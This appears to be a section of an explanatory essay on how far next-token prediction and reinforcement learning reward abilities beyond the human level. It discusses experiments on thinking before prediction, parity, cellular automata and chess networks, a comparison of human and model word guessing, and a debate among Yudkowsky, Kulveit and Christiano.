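If thinking removes a computational barrier, it should help most on tokens that take work to predict. Dong and colleagues tested this on 200 held-out samples of competition mathematics. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model that had already learned to reason in writing, and sorted tokens by the entropy of its predictions when it didn't think first. The model was unsure even about the tokens they called easy. The table shows the percentage of tokens that each version predicted correctly.

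| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no thought | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Original model, with a thought | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After Reinforcement Pre-Training, with a thought | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Before the new training, thinking made the model's predictions far worse, although it could already reason about maths problems. The extra sequential steps helped only once it had learned to use them for this task. After training, its predictions with thinking were more accurate than the original model's without it, by 3.5 percentage points on easy tokens, 4.1 on medium ones and 3.3 on hard ones. The relative gain was larger on hard tokens, where correct predictions rose by 16 per cent, compared with 8 per cent on easy ones. The trained model predicted about as well as one with 32 billion parameters, more than twice its size.

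Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, compared this method with a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, that predicted tokens without generating a thought first. They also introduced RMT, a method that limits the length of thoughts, moves gradually from easy to hard tokens, and continues ordinary next-token training on the tokens it does not select for thinking. They tested on the same collection of maths problems.

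| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, no thought | 42.0 | 31.7 | 19.6 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, no thought | 47.9 | 34.6 | 25.0 | 35.8 |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | 48.7 | 35.8 | 23.0 | 35.9 |
| RMT, starting from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.5 | 44.0 | 34.1 | 46.9 |
| RMT, starting from Qwen3-14B | 76.9 | 55.8 | 44.6 | 59.1 |

On average, Reinforcement Pre-Training did no better than Qwen3-14B did without reasoning first, and it did worse on hard tokens. However, Dong and colleagues had started from the weaker R1-Distill model, and their method improved on that model by 4.7 points on average, slightly more than in their own tests.

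RMT's much larger gains are weaker evidence for the value of thinking than they appear. Without the ordinary next-token training, its averages fell to 33.8 and 42.4 per cent, which removes 83 and 72 per cent of its gains over the two starting models. The effects of the method's parts do not simply add up, since dropping the length limit or the gradual schedule also lowered the better model's average by more than ten points. But Tian and colleagues did not test a model given only the ordinary training on the same text. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning how people write competition solutions, which is part of the unlearned loss and needs no extra computation during prediction.

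One example shows why long reasoning can fail. A solution to a problem about six students leaving a row of seats defines a probability and breaks off after "is the". The model from Reinforcement Pre-Training generated 1,376 tokens, which included "number", "case" and "reciprocal" as candidates, and predicted "same". RMT generated 165 tokens and correctly predicted "probability". The writer could have used several of these words. More reasoning can't determine which one the writer chose, so a good sense of how often writers use each phrase is more useful.

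### Chess games with the final board first

A computational barrier can also affect what a model learns when it has no room for intermediate reasoning. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on games from the chess site Lichess in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position of the pieces, and the other reversed the order.

In one sample game, a black knight goes from b8 to c6, back to b8 and then to d7. A predictor that reads the moves first only has to track the pieces to place the knight on d7. If it reads the board first, it has to infer how the knight got there, and nothing on the board rules out the direct route, which takes one move instead of three. The board still narrows down the possible games, and each correct inference from it lowers the loss on some of the moves.

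The lowest possible loss for a whole game is the same in both formats, but the networks had a higher loss and learned more structure when the board came first. This difference did not appear at small computing budgets, where the networks probably learned only surface patterns that both formats share.

To test whether the additional structure was useful, Finzi and colleagues further trained networks with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of each of two tasks. On difficult puzzles that ask for the best move, the two formats led to equal accuracy. When the networks had to judge how far ahead one side was on a nine-grade scale, those that had seen the board first were clearly more accurate. Finzi and colleagues think that recovering the moves forced these networks to represent positions in more depth.

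A simpler explanation is that the layout of the evaluation task favoured the board-first networks. Each evaluation example was a board, a separator and a grade, and these networks had trained on games that also began with a board and the same separator. The other networks had seen boards only at the end. However, the puzzles consisted of moves, which should if anything have favoured the networks trained on moves first, and those networks did no better on them. The result is promising evidence that networks can learn more from a harder order, but the networks were small and they improved on only one of the two tasks.

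### Shortcuts for a cellular automaton

Finzi and colleagues studied the effect of limited computation more directly with rule 54, the cellular automaton whose shapes travel and collide. They ran it for 64 steps and compared two networks that predicted the final row. One predicted it directly from the first row. The other wrote out every fourth row, as in a chain of thought, so it produced 16 rows instead of one. Each cell in a written row depends on only nine cells of the row written before it, whereas a cell in the final row can depend on the whole starting row.

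At small budgets, the direct network described the data more briefly than the network that wrote out the steps. It could not simulate the automaton in one pass, but it could improve its predictions by learning which shapes occur, how fast they move and what happens when they meet. Its learnable structure rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the network that wrote out the steps suddenly became the better choice. The learnable structure of the best program then dropped sharply, because applying one simple rule repeatedly takes a very short program and needs no catalogue of shapes and collisions. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage.

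The networks probably learned such a catalogue, but Finzi and colleagues inferred this from the measurements and did not identify the shapes inside the networks. They consider the sudden drop uncommon and expect that, for ordinary text, more computation will reveal more structure at any realistic compute budget. A short program that simulated the physics of the world might in principle predict human writing, but no one could run it, so a predictor has to learn about people, places and arguments instead.

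### Parity, a short calculation that training misses

The network that failed to factor products of five-digit primes may have had too few sequential steps, or it may never have learned the method. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied a case where only the second explanation is possible. Their networks had to tell whether the number of ones among 50 random bits was odd or even (the parity of the bits). Even a shallow transformer can represent this calculation by adding up the ones and checking whether the total is odd.

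Three quarters of the training sequences gave the 50 bits followed directly by their parity. The other quarter showed the working, which was the parity of the first bit, of the first two bits, and so on up to all 50. After training on more than ten million sequences, a network that always chose the most likely next token still got the parity right only half the time.

Parity is hard to learn directly because, as with SHA-256, partial progress does not lower the loss. Someone who knows 49 of the 50 bits can still only guess whether their sum is odd. The intermediate steps are easy to learn because each value depends only on the previous value and one more bit.

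No predictor can determine in advance whether a sequence will include the working, and this uncertainty adds 0.81 bits to the loss. A network that can't compute the parity loses one more bit on each sequence without working, or 0.75 bits on average. Since a network of the same kind could have computed the parity in one pass, those 0.75 bits are unlearned loss rather than a computational gap.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer. Accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent after very few further sequences, and the typical response grew from one token to 50. The network had learned to write out the working every time rather than to compute parity in one pass.

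The model could already do this before the switch. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled from it at random instead of always taking the most likely token, a quarter of the responses included the working and gave the right answer. The rest were guesses, which were right half the time, so overall accuracy was ¼ + ¾ · ½ = 62.5 per cent. Suppose training keeps only the correct responses. Out of eight responses, two with working and three correct guesses remain, so the share with working rises from 25 to 40 per cent. Each round doubles the odds that a response includes the working, from 1:3 to 2:3, 4:3 and 8:3.

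The most likely response changes before the working reaches a majority. If a share p of the sequences include it, a response that begins with the correct first value continues with more working with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p},$$

because half of the guesses begin with the same value by luck. This probability exceeds one half when p is above one third, which matches the threshold that Tsilivis and colleagues observed when they varied the share in the training text.

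Reinforcement learning improved the network's answers but worsened its text prediction. Three quarters of the original sequences omit the working, so a network that gave this omission a probability of 1 in 1,000 would lose about 11 bits on each of them. The method also needs worked examples. They can be rare, but the proof by Tsilivis and colleagues requires that their share not shrink exponentially as the number of input bits grows. With only 11 or 12 input bits, ordinary next-token training eventually succeeded without reinforcement learning.

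Language models trained on real text behave in a similar way. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares models from the open Olmo and Qwen families before and after reinforcement learning. On maths problems, the next-token predictions of the original and trained models differed most at the first two tokens of a response and largely agreed after that. Reinforcement learning had mainly made the models more likely to open with a particular cue, after which they reasoned better. Starting the original model's response with that cue matched the gains from about 100 steps of reinforcement learning for Olmo and 50 for Qwen. Much of the improvement therefore came from a way of working that the models had already learned from next-token prediction but seldom used.

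## Which barriers reward abilities beyond the human level

The parity networks learned to write out intermediate steps because each correct step lowered the loss. A list of hashes has no such steps, so a network learns almost nothing from the high loss there. The table compares the six kinds of text by how low the loss could go, how much work that would take, and what a network gains by improving.

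| Text | Information floor | Computation needed to approach it | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash, then its plaintext | Practically zero | 10,000 hashes for a common password, infeasible for a random 128-bit string | Learning the format, memorising repeated pairs |
| A product, then its prime factors | Zero | Microseconds for 10 digits, infeasible by published methods for 617 | Estimating the size of the factors, dividing |
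| A summary, then the text | Whatever the earlier text leaves open, such as 4.37 bits for the heads in 100 flips | Little for coin flips, unknown for real summaries | Calibration, knowledge of what summaries usually contain |
| Experimental results and news | The part due to chance and unreported conditions | Unknown | Knowledge of earlier findings, inference about causes |
| Clues, then the culprit | Low if the clues are sufficient | Grows with the number of explanations to compare | Inference from clues, knowledge of the genre |
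| Text that took hours to write | Zero for a calculation, higher where the writer chose freely | More sequential steps than one forward pass allows | Shortcuts, and written reasoning if the model can think before it predicts |

A single page often has more than one barrier. In a results section, for example, the predictor lacks the information it needs to predict the measured effect, but once the effect is known, predicting whether it is significant takes only a short calculation. The barrier therefore depends on the token and the predictor, and the loss alone doesn't identify it.

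### Adding text, computation or difficulty

When a model has a high loss on a token Y that follows a context X, researchers can add the text Z that seems to be missing and measure the loss again. If Y is the number of heads in a hundred coin flips, listing the flips before it reduces the loss from 4.37 bits to zero, because the flips supply information that X lacked. But the loss can also fall when Z contains no new information. Running subtotals on a supermarket receipt make the total easy to predict, although the prices already determined it. A fall in loss indicates missing information only if Z would also have helped a predictor with unlimited computation.

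The opposite mistake is also possible. If the results of 1,000 coin flips appear before their SHA-256 hash, the information floor for the hash drops from almost 256 bits to zero. A network that can't compute SHA-256 still has a loss of 256 bits on the hash, so the flips seem to add no information about it.

Another test is to let the same model write a chain of thought before it predicts Y. The chain of thought adds no information about Y, so if the expected loss falls, part of the original loss must have been above the floor. If the loss doesn't fall, the model may be unable to use the extra steps. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B couldn't use them until Dong and colleagues trained it for the task. Switching to a larger model is a less clear test, because a larger model also stores more facts. Adding a search engine is even less clear, because it adds text as well as computation.

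Researchers can also make the problem larger and measure how fast the work grows. Following twice as many swaps in the shell game takes twice as many steps, whereas adding one random bit to a plaintext doubles the number of candidates to hash. When a text gives the number of heads before the flips, no amount of work helps predict that number at any problem size, and the loss on it grows with its entropy.

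This test can mistake a failure to learn for an infeasible calculation. Ordinary training taught networks to compute the parity of 11 or 12 bits but not of 50, even though anyone can find the parity of 50 bits by counting the ones. The test also measures only the methods that people know. Scientific American reported that someone named Lu had found a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a challenge number ten digits longer than the one factored in 2020, and had explained very little about the method. Finally, the difficulty of most ordinary writing can't be adjusted separately from the rest of the text. For example, nobody can double the number of suspects in a novel and leave everything else unchanged.

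### What makes an ability worth learning

Training rewards an ability according to how much loss it removes and how often it does so. Write fᵢ for the share of tokens of kind i in the training text, and gᵢ for the number of bits the ability saves on each of them. Over D tokens, the ability shortens the two-part code if

$$D\sum_i f_i\,g_i\;>\;\ell,$$

where ℓ is the number of bits it takes to describe the ability. The following figures are invented, for a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

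| Ability | How often it helps | Saving each time (bits) | Average saving per token (bits) | Total saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who "she" refers to | Once in 100 tokens | 0.2 | 0.002 | 30 billion |
| Solving a Sudoku | Once in 100 million tokens | 100 | 0.000001 | 15 million |
| Factoring a 617-digit product | Once in a billion tokens | 500 | 0.0000005 | 7.5 million |

Learning about pronouns saves 2,000 times as many bits in total as learning to solve Sudoku and 4,000 times as many as learning to factor, so a network with limited room should learn about pronouns first. The two rarer abilities can still be worth learning. If each took 100,000 bits to describe, Sudoku would save 150 times that many bits and factoring 75 times. The important difference between them is that short, fast programs exist for solving Sudoku, but nobody has published one for factoring large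 products.

An ability must also be possible to find. Training changes a network by following the slope of the average loss, which is a weighted sum of the slopes for the different kinds of token:

$$\nabla L=\sum_i f_i\,\nabla L_i.$$

The value of each loss Lᵢ does not appear on the right-hand side, so a high loss has no effect on training if no small change to the network would lower it. For example, a network might give equal probability to each of the 16 possible characters of a hash. Training on each character then raises that character's score in proportion to 15/16 and lowers each of the other scores in proportion to 1/16. The character in that position varies from page to page, so these corrections cancel out over many pages. They would add up only if the network already computed something related to the correct character. If the same page keeps recurring, they do add up, and the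 network memorises it.

If a token is computationally infeasible to predict, a model can lower its loss on it only slightly, beyond what it gains by learning the format and memorising repeated text. If the context lacks the necessary information, a model can lower its loss by learning what usually follows and assigning calibrated probabilities, but only to the floor set by the remaining uncertainty. If the prediction is feasible but takes a lot of computation, better inference lowers the loss, and training can improve that inference gradually as long as partial progress also lowers the loss.

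Training rewards general abilities more than narrow ones because general abilities reduce the loss on many kinds of text. For example, comparing several explanations for the same evidence helps predict detective novels, medical case reports and forum threads about broken printers, while factoring large numbers helps predict very little text. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Ward A pointed out that the loss counts every token equally, while people test models on a tiny selection, such as the name of the country after "Nairobi, the capital of". Ward A concluded that human tests greatly underestimate what models have learned. Equal weighting also limits the reward for hard inference, since most tokens in ordinary writing don't need it.

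Whether abilities beyond the human level improve prediction depends on what produced the text. A model predicting the next position in Brahe's journal can keep gaining from better astronomy after it has surpassed every astronomer of the time, because the position depends on the motion of Mars. A chess move depends on what the player understood, so once a model understands the position as well as the player did, further skill at chess helps only if it reveals something about the player's choice. The strength of the pressure towards superhuman inference depends on how much of the loss on ordinary text would remain for a model that knew everything in its training data but reasoned only as well as a human expert, which nobody has measured.

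### Yudkowsky, Kulveit and Christiano

Yudkowsky is right that the training objective does not stop rewarding ability at the human level. A commenter called BabyBeluga described conversations with skilled Google engineers who believed that networks trained on the internet could not exceed human intelligence, until they considered the list of hashes. The list is a good counterexample to the claim that the objective imposes this limit, but a network has less to learn from it than from any other text.

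Kulveit argued that people, like models, have an unlimited objective. Human brains predict their sensory input, among other things, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Kulveit's example was a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required predicting the combined results of an enormous number of particle collisions. Brains and networks both have limits, however, and in Kulveit's view the useful comparison is between the data they receive, how they are built, and how they divide limited computation among the things they could predict.

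This objection is strong for hashes, large primes and made-up words, which a network would waste capacity trying to predict. It is weaker for results sections and clues, where a bounded predictor can make progress and the gains recur across many texts. A network's limits also need not match human ones, since a network can train on more papers than a person could read but can't work on a problem for hours within a single forward pass.

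The encrypted game of rock-paper-scissors came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a language model is best understood as a predictor and would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But performance on the prediction task can keep improving almost indefinitely, so Christiano thought one could infer little from the task's difficulty about a model far from the limit. Christiano suggested that matching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task is probably much easier than matching human performance on the human task. When another commenter asked why the difficulty wouldn't matter, Christiano answered with the example of the game, which a player can win a third of the time by guessing.

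The RSA analogy fits an infeasible barrier, but a cost barrier is more like a set of riddles that range from easy to very hard. Suppose the opponent's move is the answer to a riddle instead of being encrypted. A player who solves the easiest tenth of the riddles and guesses the rest wins 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 40 per cent of the games, and one who solves half of them wins 67 per cent. The score measures skill because it rises with each new riddle the player learns to solve.

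Christiano also asked where a model's most useful thinking comes from. The model might reason in its own way to predict what a person will write, or it might learn to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons that they work for people. Christiano proposed the news-story test described earlier to tell these apart. Christiano expected direct prediction to be better in some ways, because models have absorbed knowledge about news stories that people lack, but thought imitating human steps would be the most useful approach for most economically relevant tasks.

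A model that copies human reasoning steps can still get better results than humans. A person who gets each step of a 50-step argument right 99 per cent of the time gets the whole argument right 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 per cent of the time. A model that makes the same kinds of step with a tenth of the errors gets it right 95 per cent of the time. It can also try many more arguments than any person could. If no human could reach the same conclusions from the same evidence, this would count as superhuman cognition, even though every step was familiar. Christiano expected copied steps to become unimportant for a predictor close to the limit, but also expected AI to transform the world well before any model got there. How much current models depend on copied steps is therefore an empirical question.

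### People and models at guessing the next word

Direct comparisons show that models passed people at next-token prediction long ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* reports 18,530 guesses about web text by 60 people, who saw the correct token after each guess. They were right 29 per cent of the time on average, against 56 per cent for GPT-3, which dates from 2020. GPT-Neo-125M, about a thousandth the size of GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice helped little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

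Some of this gap comes from the format of the test. Tokens include punctuation and fragments of words, and the participants hadn't studied how the software divides text. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably.

A second experiment estimated people's loss, which is harder because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Participants saw the real next token beside one that GPT-2-small had generated and gave the odds between them. Enough of these comparisons determine a probability. Suppose there are only two alternatives, and someone thinks the real token is twice as likely as one and four times as likely as the other. The probability they assign to the real token is then 1/(1 + ½ + ¼) ≈ 57 per cent. People did worse than GPT-2-small by this estimate, but the method also penalised them for poor calibration and allowed only 11 answers.

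Recent papers disagree about how large the gap is between models and people at predicting text. Quach, Nguyen and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *Encoding EEG Signals to Examine Human-Like Next-Word Prediction Behaviour in Language Models* that advanced models were close to people in accuracy. Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that models predict much better than readers do. Part of their evidence comes from reading times. People read predictable words faster, and until about 2022, models that predicted text better also estimated reading times better. With later, stronger models the relationship reversed, because many words were far more predictable to the models than to readers.

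Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage to memory. A typical English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore more likely than most readers to predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in". It can also copy a name or a passage from thousands of words earlier, which readers have usually forgotten. Oh and Linzen acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is preliminary and mostly correlational. If this explanation is right, a model can predict text better than people can without being better at inference.

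One of their examples is closer to inference. Many readers stumble over "The old man the boat" because they first take "man" as a noun, when it is the verb. Models show only mild difficulty with such sentences, perhaps because they can keep several interpretations open at once. This may give them an advantage in processing, but a person can reach the same interpretation by rereading the sentence.

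### Chess networks and the players they learned from

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, titotal asked how well an advanced language model would play chess if it trained on every human game and no computer games. Titotal expected it to focus on predicting players such as Magnus Carlsen, which would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but to lose badly to Stockfish, a leading chess program built only to win.

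In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller version of this experiment. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on Lichess games written as plain text, without giving them a board or the rules, and used only games by players below a certain rating. They then measured each network's strength in 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker levels. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on.

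The improvement appeared only when the networks nearly always played the move they considered most likely. A network that has learned the true frequencies and chooses moves at random according to them behaves like a random player from its training data. If R is the average quality of a player's moves and all k players face the same positions equally often, then

$$R(\text{network})=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\text{player}_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(\text{player}_i).$$

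Always choosing the most likely move works like taking a vote among the players. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position and the other 60 per cent divide equally among six mistakes. A network that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, but one that always chooses the most common move plays it every time. If half of the players make the same mistake, however, the second network makes that mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the groups with higher rating limits, and they suspect this is why the third network failed to improve on its sources.

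The vote helped most in a few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent.

Text prediction does not reward this way of playing. In the position with six mistakes, predicting the true frequencies gives a loss of 2.5 bits, while putting 99 per cent of the probability on the best move gives a loss of about 5.5 bits, because most players choose a different move. The improvement comes from how people use the network after training. A rating of 1500 is also far below the best human play, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

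Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with facts. They trained a model on 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, and the model answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly. They also describe how a model could exceed its sources by combining facts known to different experts, without relying on voting. If one expert knows where a composer was born and another knows which river runs through that town, a model trained on both could name the river in the composer's birthplace. A person who had read both experts could make the same connection, even though neither expert could have given the answer alone.

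Much stronger play came from different training data. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one network design on two kinds of games. One set of networks, Maia-3, learned to predict moves in fast human games on Lichess. The largest, with 79 million parameters, predicted 57.1 per cent of the moves in a test set of 884,049 positions. Training the same design on games that a chess engine had played against itself added more than 100 rating points to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, and versions of it then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

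Both sets of networks learned by prediction. The engine's network learned to predict which moves a search through possible continuations had favoured, so it learned from a source stronger than any person. The comparison with Maia-3 is imperfect, because Leela also searches ahead while it plays, and Monroe and colleagues did not report any games between the two. Still, it supports titotal's view that a network can be limited by the games it learns to predict even when its design would allow much stronger play.

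Networks learn little about superhuman chess from human games, perhaps because searching ahead barely helps to predict human moves. Allie, an earlier network with 355 million parameters that Monroe and colleagues used for comparison, predicted 55.7 per cent of human moves without search and 55.9 per cent with it. Search can make a chess program much stronger, but training on human moves would do little to make a network learn it. These were fast games, and search might improve predictions more in longer ones.

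Unlike in much other writing, nearly everything in a chess record except the result comes from the players' decisions. The results section of a scientific paper also contains observations of nature, and a detective novelist knows a fact that they withhold from the reader. Chess therefore shows that human data can impose a limit, but not that all human writing does.

### Text prediction and reinforcement learning

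Developers also train the leading language models of 2026 by reinforcement learning. They choose the tasks, so a type of problem that appears once in 100 million tokens of web text can make up every example. They can also reward any correct answer. Text prediction rewards a model for expecting the proof in a textbook even if it is clumsy, whereas a program that checks proofs can reward a better one that no person has written.

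Reinforcement learning still needs occasional successes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and training can then make the successful approach more common. A model that succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts will practically never produce anything to reward. Reinforcement learning, like text prediction, therefore has practically no chance of teaching a model to factor a 617-digit product, unless the model finds a new method or developers start with smaller numbers that lead it to one.

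The experiments on parity and on the Olmo and Qwen models suggest that a language model often learns a method by predicting text, and reinforcement learning then makes the model use it. Reinforcement learning can also do much more than this. In chess, Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. A language model could follow either pattern, or one in mathematics and the other in history.

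Text prediction therefore may not account for everything a current model can do. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on the HAWK signature scheme that specialists had missed, but this does not show which stage of training taught it the necessary steps. Reading about steps that humans had used, later practicing on problems with checkable answers, and making many attempts could all have contributed.

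Researchers do not seem to have published a comparison that separates these causes for the leading models. A study could give a model the same new problems before and after reinforcement learning and allow both versions thousands of attempts. If the earlier version occasionally solved a problem, text prediction had already taught it enough to do so. The problems would need long answers that a program can check, such as formal proofs, because a model that guesses a three-digit number will be right about once in a thousand attempts. The earlier version would also have to be trained on text without output from other trained models, and such text is increasingly hard to find on the web.
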